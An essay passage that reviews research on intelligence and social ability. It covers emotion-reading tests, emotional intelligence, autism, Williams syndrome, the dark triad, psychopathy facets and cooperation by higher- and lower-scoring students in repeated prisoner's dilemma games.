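He cites another study in which gifted children scored below average on social skills and social awareness. But that study relied on the children's ratings of themselves, which are a poor measure of these abilities.

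### What the Eyes test measures

The most popular test of this kind is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. It has 36 photographs of people's eyes, each with four words such as "nervous" or "distrustful", and test-takers choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In 2014, Baker and colleagues pooled 77 correlations between IQ and scores on this test, from 3,583 people, and found an average correlation of .24. Verbal and non-verbal intelligence contributed equally.

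Some of this correlation may come from the test's format. A person who does not know the word "despondent" cannot choose it, however well he reads faces. In Peterson and Miller's *The Eyes Test as a Measure of Individual Differences* (2012), verbal IQ predicted 42 students' scores on the Eyes test, but a test of memory for faces did not. In Rosso and Riolfo's *A Further Look at Reading the Mind in the Eyes-Child Version* (2020), abstract reasoning predicted the scores of 112 Italian children, and vocabulary added nothing beyond that. The two studies differ on which ability matters, but either ability could help a person eliminate wrong answers without seeing more in the eyes.

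Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*. They reanalysed nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people and found that doing well on one photograph was only weakly related to doing well on another. If a single skill produced the answers, one would expect a stronger relationship. They also object to how the test's creators decided which answers were correct. The photographs came from magazines, so nobody knew what the people in them had felt. The creators chose a word for each picture and kept the picture if at least half of a group of 225 people agreed with their choice. When other researchers let people describe the eyes in their own words, fewer than 10% of the descriptions resembled the "correct" answer.

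Murphy and Hall defended the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test in 2024. According to *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2025), a paper by the test's critics, the pair argued that the critics had confused poor reporting with a poor test and had paid too little attention to how scores relate to other measures. Those relations support the defence only modestly. *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, a meta-analysis of 61 studies, found that scores correlated at .33 with other tests of perceiving emotion, but also at .25 with vocabulary.

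The critics have the better case about the Eyes test itself. But their objections make little difference here, because tests that use recordings of actors trying to express a known emotion show almost the same correlation with intelligence.

### Knowing what will hurt or help

A woman may see at once that her friend is miserable and then make him feel worse by explaining how he could have avoided his misfortune. Psychologists study this kind of knowledge as emotional intelligence. John Mayer and Peter Salovey's model divides it into four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to help one think, understanding their causes and development, and managing them in oneself and others.

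Tests of these abilities score people's answers, while popular questionnaires on emotional intelligence ask people to rate themselves. *Enhancing the Prediction of Emotionally Intelligent Behavior* reports a correlation of only .12 between tested and self-rated emotional intelligence. Self-rated emotional intelligence is mostly personality, since it correlates at about .85 with a general personality factor in van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues' *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence*.

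Emotional intelligence, when measured with tests, correlates moderately with general intelligence. A meta-analysis cited in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* found a correlation of .33. Sally Olderbak and her colleagues pooled 352 correlations from 15,333 people and found that the relationship differed among the four abilities. After correction for measurement error, intelligence correlated at .43 with understanding emotions, but at only about .20 with each of the other three.

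Intelligence therefore seems to help most with knowing how people are likely to feel. On these figures, about one in six people with an IQ of 130 would be worse than average at understanding emotions, compared with one in three at perceiving them and one in three at managing them.

Part of the higher figure may again come from the tests, which often describe a situation in writing and ask what the person in it would feel, so good readers have an advantage. Petrova (2026), in *Massive review confirms the connection between emotional intelligence and human flourishing*, reports that AI language models do as well as people or better on objective tests of emotional intelligence, which adds to the doubt about whether written tests measure practical skill or reading comprehension. Someone who answers correctly after half a minute's thought may still say the wrong thing in conversation, where there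 is only about a second to respond.

A further weakness of the widely used Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test is that it scores answers by agreement. If 80% of a reference group chose an answer, anyone who chooses it gets 0.80. This makes sense if most people are right about emotions, but a person who sees a resentment that nearly everyone else misses will lose marks. The test is therefore poor at separating good judges from excellent ones, and it may hide some of the advantage of very intelligent people.

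To understand irony, a listener has to work out what the speaker means from words that mean the opposite. A guest who eats a superb meal and tells his host "you really can't cook" is complimenting him, but a host who takes it literally will be hurt. *Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism* found that intelligence helps people detect irony. But in one sample of 80 people, a benevolent sense of humour predicted how well people recognised ironic praise about as well as a test of spatial ability did. People who expect goodwill from others may find it easier to recognise.

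### Whether emotional intelligence is a separate ability

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether skill with people is an ability of its own or general intelligence applied to people. Edward Thorndike proposed a separate "social intelligence" in 1920. By the 1960s Lee Cronbach thought attempts to measure it had been fruitless, largely because the tests did not distinguish it from general intelligence.

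Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, used 87 studies of 24,627 people to examine how tests of reasoning about people correlate with each other and with tests of reasoning about things, such as numbers and shapes. If there were only general intelligence, tests of reasoning about people should correlate as strongly with tests of reasoning about things as they do with each other.

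| Tests compared | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Things with things | .74 |
| People with people | .43 |
| People with things | .29 |

It did make a difference, so reasoning about people and reasoning about things are at least partly separate. However, the tests about people are only loosely related. Tests of emotional intelligence correlated at .50 with one another but at only .23 with tests of social intelligence, which is no higher than their correlation with tests about things. Mayer helped to create the idea of emotional intelligence, and another team might have sorted the tests differently.

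The most reasonable view is that emotional intelligence is one of several broad abilities, like verbal or spatial ability, that all correlate with g. People with a high IQ are therefore more likely to have high emotional intelligence, but an IQ score can't replace a test of it.

### Autism and Williams syndrome

Psychologists sometimes argue that two abilities are separate by finding a double dissociation, in which each ability is present without the other in some people. For intelligence and social understanding, the usual examples are autistic people with high IQs and people with Williams syndrome, but neither group fits this pattern as neatly as the argument requires.

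Many highly intelligent autistic people find it hard to infer what others think or feel, especially when nobody says it outright. A brilliant autistic programmer may not realise that "we should let you get on" means his visitors want to leave. *Mentalising Moderates the Link between Autism Traits and Current Gender Dysphoric Features* cites studies in which autistic people scored lower on the Eyes test than non-autistic people of similar verbal ability. But much of this evidence depends on disputed tests. Critics argue in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* that the test's problems cast considerable doubt on whether autistic adults lack this understanding at all. Someone who has difficulty reading people may also still care about them, and the programmer may be mortified to learn that he kept his visitors waiting.

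Intelligence may help some autistic people compensate for difficulty in reading others. In *The Association Between Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Performance*, Peñuelas-Calvo, Sareen and colleagues (2021) tested 84 children and adolescents with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without delayed language or low intelligence. IQ correlated at .34 with scores on the children's Eyes test, after adjusting for age. The researchers suggest that these children may use reasoning to work out what others recognise automatically. They cite a brain-scanning study in which other people showed activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when judging expressions, but autistic people did not. The case for compensation is not strong, though, because an earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, which included few studies, found that autistic children with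 higher IQs did worse on the test.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people find each other hard to read because they express themselves differently, but that researchers have counted only the autistic people's mistakes. He called this mutual difficulty the "double empathy problem". Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues found some support for it in 2016, when they filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as hearing a joke or a compliment. Viewers generally found it harder to tell what had happened to the autistic people.

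Milton's view also predicts that more information will be lost when autistic and non-autistic people communicate with each other, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a 2020 study, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, from one person to the next. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study with 311 people, published in 2025, found that mixed chains did no worse. But autistic people again passed on information as well as non-autistic people, which is hard to explain if they simply communicate badly.

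Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition caused by the loss of about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People who have it have an average IQ of around 60. They are often talkative and affectionate, approach strangers eagerly and show concern when someone is hurt, so it can seem that social skill needs little intelligence.

But sociable people do not always understand others. Many people with Williams syndrome have trouble working out what others believe or intend, and many struggle to keep the friends they make so easily. Their trust in strangers also puts them at risk of exploitation. Their case is good evidence that warmth towards others does not depend on a high IQ, but it is poor evidence about tact, since a man who hugs a stranger on a train may alarm her even if he means only to be kind.

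### Choosing what to do with the knowledge

People who recognise emotions well also tend to have more empathy and fewer antisocial traits, according to the meta-analyses that *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* reviews. This could be because seeing distress makes people kinder, or equally because kind people pay more attention to faces.

Understanding other people better may make little difference to the conduct of those who have already done serious harm. *Impact of intelligence on social cognition in mentally disordered offenders* (Ioannidis, Magnenat and colleagues, 2026) covered 75 men in a prison clinic in Geneva who had schizophrenia-related or personality disorders. The men looked at comic strips and explained what the characters were thinking. In one strip, a bird steals a man's sandwich while his back is turned, and he scolds his dog. Men with higher IQs were much more likely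 to understand the strips, but neither this understanding nor skill at recognising faces was related to whether a man's crimes were violent or whether he had reoffended. Most of the men had IQs of 80 or less and all had committed crimes, so the result may not apply to other people.

Stéphane Côté and colleagues tested the effect of motives more directly in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011). They measured how much people knew about managing emotions, for example how to calm someone down. In the first study, people who cared about being moral were more generous in a game where players could help the group at some loss to themselves. This link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. In the second, employees who were more Machiavellian, meaning readier to manipulate others for their own ends, admitted to more acts such as publicly embarrassing a colleague.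 This link was also stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

Knowledge of emotions therefore seems to make people better at what they already want to do. The study could understate this effect, because the employees reported their own misconduct and the most skilful manipulators may have concealed theirs. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013) found almost no correlation between general mental ability and the group of traits that includes Machiavellianism. Intelligence therefore does not appear to make people more manipulative, though it may help manipulators judge slightly better which weaknesses to exploit.

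### Brilliant people who manage others

Intelligence may help a little with reading and understanding people, yet brilliant people have a reputation for handling others badly. In a 2017 study, John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton gave an intelligence test to 379 managers in private companies and asked people who worked with them to rate how the managers led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

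Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind decades earlier. He reasoned that people want a leader who is cleverer than they are but whom they can still follow. A manager much cleverer than her team may propose solutions too complicated for them or use language they do not understand. On this account, the best IQ for a leader depends on the group, so a manager who seems remote in a warehouse might do well in a physics laboratory.

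The study did not measure tact. The ratings covered behavior such as setting out an inspiring vision and helping staff reach their goals. They reflect how the managers seemed to others, which may differ from how well their teams performed. The fall in the ratings is less certain than the rise because very few people have IQs far above 120.

Still, the fall could involve tactlessness even in a well-meaning manager. Kruger and Dunning thought their best students assumed that others found the tasks as easy as they did. A manager who makes the same mistake may skip the explanation her staff need and sound impatient when they ask for it. Lower politeness would make this worse, and Stanek and Ones found it weakly associated with higher intelligence. Her staff might reasonably conclude that she despises them, when she has only overestimated what they know.

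## Intelligence, compassion and callousness

Even if intelligent people understand others slightly better, they may not care more about them. A swindler, for example, can be tactful while caring nothing for his victim. Most of the evidence on caring comes from personality questionnaires, in which people say how well statements about sympathy, courtesy or ruthlessness describe them.

Psychologists usually describe personality using five broad traits, of which agreeableness is the closest to kindness. Agreeableness consists of compassion and politeness. Compassion is concern for others and a willingness to go to some trouble for people outside one's family. Politeness is respect for other people's wishes and for the rules of decent behaviour, which includes not being rude or bullying people. A person can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a nurse may sit up all night with a frightened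 patient but swear at the consultant, and a courteous landlord may evict a sick tenant without feeling any pity.

### A result that depends on one study

*Of Anchors & Sails*, by Stanek and Ones, compiles 60,690 correlations between personality and mental ability, from about two million people in more than 50 countries. Two-thirds of the correlations come from the United States. One appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (2023), lists each trait's correlation with general mental ability, their term for general intelligence. A second, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), repeats the analysis without the largest study in the collection. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

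| Trait | Samples | People | Correlation with general mental ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness as a whole | 375 | 329,621 | −.01 |
| Compassion, with Project Talent | 17 | 357,568 | .26 |
| Compassion, without Project Talent | 16 | 3,021 | −.01 |
| Politeness | 15 | 7,747 | .00 |
| Nurturance | 29 | 11,264 | .02 |
| Cooperation | 22 | 9,513 | .00 |
| Lack of aggression | 37 | 23,318 | .00 |
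| Not being manipulative | 46 | 14,658 | −.02 |
| Tender-mindedness | 24 | 6,753 | −.05 |
| Modesty | 21 | 18,561 | −.13 |

The result for compassion stands out. If it is right, only about 30% of people with an IQ of 130 are less compassionate than average. But 99% of the participants were in Project Talent, and larger samples count for more in the average, so this one study determined the result whatever the other 16 found. The result also looks more certain than it is, because the narrow margin of error, from .25 to .27, mostly reflects the size of that study.

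In 1960, Project Talent gave several hundred thousand American high-school students tests of vocabulary, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and asked them to describe themselves on ten traits. One of these traits, "social sensitivity", is almost certainly what Stanek and Ones counted as compassion. The name suggests noticing other people's feelings as well as caring about them. Intelligent people are slightly better at noticing, which could account for part of the correlation.

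The way students filled in the questionnaire could account for more of it. In the results that rely heavily on Project Talent, more intelligent people also described themselves as harder-working (.32), more energetic (.23) and more even-tempered (.29). These descriptions may be accurate. But a student who was bored or could not read well would have done badly on the ability tests and might also have ticked answers almost at random. Most people describe themselves favourably, so random answers would have made that student look less kind, less hard-working and less calm.

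The figure without Project Talent also has a weakness, since the 16 remaining samples average fewer than 200 people each. Its margin of error runs from −.08 to .06. Many participants may also have been students or employees, who have a narrower range of IQs. That would weaken any correlation, but one of .26 would probably fall only to about .18.

Larger samples gave similar results to the 16 small ones. Outside Project Talent, compassion correlated at −.05 with inductive reasoning (working out a rule from examples) among 25,481 people in 39 samples, and at −.07 with reasoning ability more broadly among 41,967 people in 42 samples. The value close to zero is therefore more reliable for people in general. The .26 from Project Talent is good evidence only about how American teenagers described themselves in 1960.

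The related traits of tolerance and trust rose with general mental ability, with correlations of .22 and .09 respectively, and these results relied less heavily on a single study. But tolerance correlated at −.10 with reasoning ability in a different set of samples, so its link with intelligence depends on which tests people took.

### Politeness and modesty

Politeness was unrelated to general mental ability but slightly lower in people who scored higher on some specific abilities. Its correlation was −.12 with inductive reasoning, −.16 with quantitative reasoning and −.22 with knowledge of general science. Someone with an inductive reasoning score equivalent to an IQ of 130 would have about a 60% chance of being less polite than average.

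These results may also depend on very few studies. The figure for reasoning about quantities comes from 72,068 people but only three samples. Sex differences could also contribute, because men tend to describe themselves as less agreeable than women do and have often scored higher on tests of science knowledge.

*Of Anchors & Sails* offers two explanations for the fall in politeness. One is that psychological energy is limited, so people who put more of it into mathematics or science have less left for restraining rudeness. The other is that able people can get what they want without being polite. Stanek and Ones think compassion is different because helping others earns "social credit", goodwill that people can draw on when they need help themselves.

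These explanations are guesses made to fit the correlations, and none of the pooled studies measured psychological energy or social credit. The rise in compassion that one of them is meant to explain also largely disappears when Project Talent is excluded. The idea that able people have less need to be polite is easier to believe, since a hospital may put up with a rude surgeon if nobody else can do the operation. But it would apply only where other people value the ability, and an intelligent shop assistant who is rude to customers may lose his job.

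Modesty correlated at −.13 with general mental ability, though at only −.01 with inductive reasoning. Even the larger correlation is weak evidence about kindness. A woman with an IQ of 130 who writes that she is cleverer than most people will lose marks for modesty, but she is right, and it isn't unkind to know one's own strengths. A modest person may also be selfish.

### The dark triad

Callousness combines low compassion with a readiness to hurt or use people. Psychologists often study it through the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Narcissistic people feel superior, boast and want to dominate others. Machiavellian people are cold and ready to manipulate, and psychopathic people are also impulsive and antisocial. The three traits overlap a good deal.

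Moritz Michels (2021), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled 143 studies and found that intelligence had no meaningful relation to narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, even though manipulating people successfully seems to require intelligence. The correlation was .02 for both narcissism and Machiavellianism, and neither differed reliably from zero. For psychopathy it was −.08, across 34,253 people. The psychopathy result is the firmest, because the other two each rested on fewer than 3,000 people.

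Michels points out that people who tend to manipulate others are not necessarily good at it. A man who lies to everyone he meets may be a poor liar. Michels also mentions research that found cognitive ability unrelated to honesty-humility, a trait whose low end overlaps heavily with the dark triad.

Stanek and Ones's figures for general mental ability are almost the same, at .03 for narcissism and .01 for Machiavellianism. Their results for inductive reasoning are harder to interpret. Machiavellianism correlated with it at .13, which suggests that better reasoners are slightly more manipulative, but not being manipulative also correlated with it, at .08, which suggests the reverse. The first figure comes from only four samples and the second from 132, so there is little reason to favor the first.

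### Psychopathy, part by part

*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies and found a correlation of −.07 between IQ and psychopathy. This is close to Michels's figure, as expected, since the two analyses share many studies. The paper also reports separate results for the four parts, or facets, of psychopathy. The correlations below are not corrected for measurement error.

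| Facet | What it covers | Overall IQ | Verbal IQ | Non-verbal IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, lying | .14 | −.03 | .05 |
| Affective | Callousness, lack of remorse and empathy | −.16 | −.18 | −.12 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, lack of long-term plans | −.05 | −.19 | −.17 |
| Antisocial | Early behaviour problems, crime | −.12 | −.18 | −.20 |

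The total of −.07 therefore hides differences between the facets. Callousness was slightly less common among people with higher IQs, but this link is not visible when the interpersonal and affective facets are combined into a single score, as many researchers do. That score correlated with IQ at only .01.

The positive figure of .14 for charm and lying is doubtful. Overall IQ combines verbal and non-verbal ability, so a trait almost unrelated to both should be almost unrelated to overall IQ. The .14 must therefore come from a different set of studies. It also only just reached statistical significance, and Michels found no relation between intelligence and this facet.

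The affective facet has the most consistent results. It correlates negatively and reliably with all three measures of IQ, though the effect is modest. If both traits follow bell curves, a correlation of −.16 means that about 37% of people with an IQ of 130 are more callous than average, and about 5% are among the most callous tenth of the population.

They also do not show that intelligence makes people less callous. Clinicians who score psychopathy partly from records may infer a lack of remorse from a long list of convictions. If less intelligent people are convicted more often, they could look more callous than they are. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), an earlier version of the analysis, suggests that psychopathy could also lower IQ. Psychopathic children may miss more school through truancy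 and suspension, and schooling modestly raises IQ. Some of the same genes may also affect both psychopathy and intelligence.

In the same version, intelligence correlated with total psychopathy at −.19 in samples of women but had no reliable relation to it in samples of men. The researchers had not expected this difference and could not explain it. If it is real, we can infer little from the average correlation about men, who tend to score higher on psychopathy and are usually the ones stereotyped as brilliant psychopaths.

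### The evil genius

That stereotype goes back at least to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose influential 1941 account of psychopathy listed "good intelligence" among its features. Novels and films have since made the stereotype familiar through characters such as Hannibal Lecter. Michels thinks Cleckley mostly meant people who seemed intellectual, not people of high ability. Cleckley also described individual cases, from which we cannot tell how common such people are.

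*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* found no support in 48 samples for either of two rival hypotheses. The first, which it calls the "evil genius" hypothesis, is that highly intelligent people tend to have exploitative personalities. The second, the "compensatory" hypothesis, is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to make up for their disadvantage.

Much of the research on psychopathy takes place in prisons, so it may miss clever psychopaths who stay out of them. This review left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and its correlations between intelligence and the three dark traits still ranged only from −.05 to .03, according to Clearer Thinking. But studies outside prison may also miss clever psychopaths, because they mostly rely on questionnaires and a clever psychopath may see the advantage of hiding his character.

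A straight-line correlation could also miss a small group of highly intelligent psychopaths among a larger number of less intelligent ones. Michels looked for such a group by combining the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, with an average IQ of about 93. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was −.32, much stronger than in the meta-analysis. A straight line accounted for 10.4% of the variation in IQ and curves accounted for at most 11.3%, so there was little sign of a separate, highly intelligent group.

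The −.32 is hard to interpret because most of the seven studies had shown correlations of around −.1 when analysed separately. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relation. But the combined figure could also reflect differences between the studies' samples. If one study had sampled very psychopathic prisoners with little education and another had sampled less psychopathic patients with more education, combining them would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within either group.

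Part of the stereotype may come from mistaking boldness for psychopathy. Some psychopathy questionnaires include fearlessness and social confidence, which Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found correlated with IQ at .15. Researchers disagree about whether these traits belong to psychopathy, since a good firefighter needs them too. Narcissism may also contribute, because narcissistic people tend to think they are highly intelligent and like to appear so, and others may believe them.

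Evil geniuses can still exist. If IQ and psychopathy were unrelated and both followed bell curves, a city of a million people would have about 230 with an IQ of 130 or more who were also among the most psychopathic 1%. With a correlation of −.07, it would have about 140. A few of them could do enough harm to make people keep believing the stereotype.

### What people say about their own kindness

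The results for compassion and agreeableness rely mainly on people's descriptions of themselves. Vazire's research suggests that such descriptions are least reliable for traits that nearly everyone wants to have. People also judge themselves against those around them, so a hospice nurse may call herself no kinder than average because she is comparing herself with other nurses.

Correcting for measurement error does not solve this problem, because it accounts only for random error, such as a misread question. If a vain man exaggerates his kindness on every item, his answers will be very consistent, and his exaggeration will still be counted as kindness after the correction.

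However, poor self-knowledge alone probably cannot hide a large link between intelligence and kindness. Suppose agreeableness scores correlate at only .5 with how kind people are, and that the errors are unrelated to intelligence. A true correlation of .3 between intelligence and kindness would then appear as .15. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −.01 among almost 330,000 people. A true correlation of .3 would be hidden only if intelligent people underrated their own kindness more than others do. The modesty results give no reason to expect this, since intelligent people were, if anything, slightly less modest.

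Ratings by friends would help, as would watching what people do when kindness costs them money. But even an accurate measure of how kindly people behave would leave their final goals uncertain. Polite conduct is especially poor evidence of those goals, because a salesman may be courteous all day for the sake of his commission. Machiavellianism scores are ambiguous in a different way, because a charity worker who flatters and deceives officials to get food to refugees may agree with many of the questionnaire's statements about manipulation, even though she cares about the refugees for their own sake.

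Measures of compassion and of the affective facet of psychopathy come closer to measuring prosocial motivation, because they concern whether other people's suffering matters to someone, but they still depend heavily on feeling. A man who is rarely moved by anyone's distress may give a tenth of his income to the poor every year because he thinks their lives matter as much as his own. He could score low on a sympathy questionnaire, while someone who weeps at the news and gives nothing could score much higher.

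Stanek and Ones's idea of social credit treats helping others as an investment, but that doesn't necessarily make compassion instrumental. A trait can benefit people without the benefit being their reason for acting. Parents who love their children may be better cared for in old age, but few of them love their children for that reason.

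## Intelligence, cooperation and honesty when money is at stake

Economists study kindness by paying people to play games in which helping someone else costs money. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two prisoners who can each shorten their own sentence by testifying against the other. Two players, here called Anna and Ben, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one much-used version they earn these amounts:

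| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | Anna 48, Ben 48 | Anna 12, Ben 50 |
| Anna defects | Anna 50, Ben 12 | Anna 25, Ben 25 |

Anna earns more by defecting whatever Ben does, since 50 is more than 48 and 25 is more than 12. The same is true of Ben. But if they both defect, they get 25 each when they could have had 48.

### Why repetition makes cooperation pay

Suppose Anna and Ben may play again, and Ben will cooperate until Anna defects and then defect for good. If Anna defects now, she earns 2 units more in this round but 23 fewer in every later round (25 instead of 48). If the chance of another round is always *p*, she can expect *p*/(1 − *p*) more rounds. Cooperating therefore earns her more on average if 23*p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, that is, if *p* is above 0.08.

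In practice Anna needs a better chance than that, because she does not know what Ben will do. If he always defects, she loses 13 units by trying to cooperate the first time. With a 75% chance of another round, a match lasts four rounds on average. If Ben returns cooperation, she expects to earn 192 units by cooperating, compared with 125 by defecting. That gain of 67 makes cooperating worth the risk if at least 16% of players return cooperation. With a 50% chance of another round, she would gain only 21, and at least 38% of players would have to return cooperation.

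Anna can make this calculation without caring about Ben. Someone who reasons well but wants only to make money would cooperate if the chance of another round were high enough, and a kind person would probably cooperate too. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence of prosocial motivation, even though it is prosocial behaviour.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used this game to compare groups of students. In their main experiment, 130 students at the University of Warwick took a test of abstract reasoning. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in separate sessions from the rest. The researchers did not tell the students how they had formed the groups. A computer paired the players anonymously. After each round, a pair had a 75%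 chance of playing another, and when their match ended, the computer gave them new partners.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring groups. If intelligence had made people kinder to strangers, the groups would probably have differed from the start. In some sessions the researchers asked the students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and both sets of groups gave similar answers.

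Much of the gap came from small lapses. Across all the sessions with a 75% chance of another round, players who had just cooperated with each other defected in the next round only 2.5% of the time, but lower scorers did so more often than higher scorers. Proto and his colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule and can repeat it but fail to apply it. Small differences in how often players lapse add up. If each player lapsed in 1% of rounds, 94% of pairs who began by cooperating would still be doing so in the fourth round, but only 69% would if each lapsed in 6%. People who have been let down are also less likely to cooperate with their next partner.

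The researchers count these defections as errors because none of the usual strategies calls for them. But some may have been deliberate. A student who grabbed 2 extra units and did not think about the next round would look the same as one who lost track of the plan. Either way the player showed poor foresight or poor concentration, not necessarily ill will. (Each unit was worth 0.4p, so the temptation was less than a penny.)

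Other games helped show when intelligence matters. In the stag hunt, both players earn most by choosing the joint option, and neither can gain by switching away from it. In the battle of the sexes, one player gets 48 and the other 25 if they agree on who should have more, and both get nothing if they disagree. The fair solution is to take turns getting the 48. Another version adds a compromise that gives both players 48, but either can get 52 by breaking it.

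| Game | Chance of another round | Immediate gain from deserting a cooperative partner | Difference between higher and lower groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | 2 | Higher groups cooperated far more |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 75% | 4 | Higher groups compromised more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | 2 | Little, apart from one session |
| Stag hunt | 75% | None | None |
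| Battle of the sexes | 75% | None | Similar earnings, but higher groups took turns more |

The gap was large only when players had to weigh a small gain now against a bigger loss later, as one would expect if intelligence works through foresight.

When the prisoner's dilemma had a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in most groups, as the greater risk would suggest, but it rose in one of the four higher-scoring sessions. Proto and colleagues treat that session as an anomaly. With only four sessions, though, it may mean that higher-scoring players sometimes establish cooperation even when it is risky. The safer conclusion is that they do not cooperate unconditionally, since cooperation stayed flat or fell in the other three sessions.

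The researchers also sorted 114 other students by agreeableness. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but this lead had nearly disappeared by the end, as everyone learned what paid. Intelligence, by contrast, had no effect at first and a large one later.

### Other evidence, and mixed groups

Players in a session influence one another, so the main comparison is effectively between only four higher-scoring groups and four lower-scoring ones. But the same team found similar results with 214 people in Heidelberg (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). This time cooperation also rose in the lower-scoring groups, though more slowly and not as far. The higher scorers had IQs of about 102 to 127, so neither experiment can show what happens among people with IQs of 140.

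Earlier studies also linked intelligence to cooperation. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from different American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admission test. Students at these universities also differ in wealth, upbringing and much else, so this is only indirect evidence about intelligence. In 1999 Segal and Hershberger had twins play 100 rounds against each other, and the pair's average IQ correlated at .31 with how often they both cooperated. This link appeared even though twins have many reasons to cooperate that strangers do not.

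How often people cooperate also depends on who they play with. In Heidelberg, some groups mixed higher and lower scorers. In the first 20 matches, people in the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than people in mixed groups. Lower scorers learned to cooperate faster and earned more in mixed groups, while higher scorers earned somewhat less than they did among themselves. After a partner defected, higher scorers in mixed groups were also less likely to cooperate in the next round than they were among themselves.

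This harshness may have helped the lower scorers by teaching them that defecting was unprofitable. But kindness need not have been the motive, because a clever egoist would also punish defectors if he expected to meet them, or people like them, again.

### When players know each other's scores

Players in the Warwick and Heidelberg experiments were anonymous, but in ordinary life people usually have some idea of how clever their colleagues are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when players have this information. Their 430 participants took a reasoning test and then played repeated games, with 100 of them playing the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the conditions, each player saw his own score and a narrow range containing his partner's.

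Disclosure made players about 12 percentage points less likely to open a match by cooperating. The effect was clearest for the higher scorer in each pair, and it grew with the difference in scores. Evidence of the effect was mixed for lower scorers, but they earned about 2.3 units less in the first round of a match than lower scorers did without disclosure.

The researchers think the higher scorers did not trust less able partners to see the value of cooperating. That distrust may have been justified, given how the lower-scoring groups had played in Warwick. But a player who defects first because he expects his partner to defect often causes the defection he feared, and he treats a partner who has done nothing wrong as a defector.

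In the battle of the sexes, when the shares were 48 and 25, higher scorers who knew their partner had scored lower were about 6 percentage points more likely to hold out for the larger share. They gained nothing by it, because the two players disagreed more often. When the smaller share was only 12, higher scorers were no longer more likely to hold out. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that they expected more resistance in that case, since the partner had more to lose by giving in.

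These results limit what we can conclude from the anonymous games. Intelligence seems to help people maintain a profitable partnership with someone they consider their equal, but it may make them worse partners to people they look down on, even when both would earn more by trusting each other.

### Games with no second round

Researchers can separate kindness from foresight by having two strangers play a game only once, without ever learning each other's names. Defecting then has no later consequences for the player, so a clever egoist will always defect.

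Kanazawa and Fontaine write in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that about half of people cooperate even when the game has only one round. Some may be kind, but others may not have realized that there is no second round. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that players cooperated less as they gained experience if the chance of another round was too low to sustain cooperation. The same happens in single-round games. So part of what looks like generosity in beginners is probably confusion or habit.

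Kanazawa and Fontaine tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, who could win up to £5. Those who scored in the lower half on an intelligence test cooperated 53% of the time, compared with 37% for the upper half. The researchers think intelligent people more easily grasp an unnatural situation in which nobody can find out what they did. In support of this, cooperation rose from 35% to 56% when players sat in front of a film of a man who sometimes looked into the camera. The film seemed to influence only the lower-scoring half, though the difference between the halves could have been due to chance.

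The 16-point gap in cooperation could also be due to chance, since groups of 38 and 30 people are too small to measure it to within about 20 points either way. An analysis that used everyone's exact score did find an effect, but it was barely significant.

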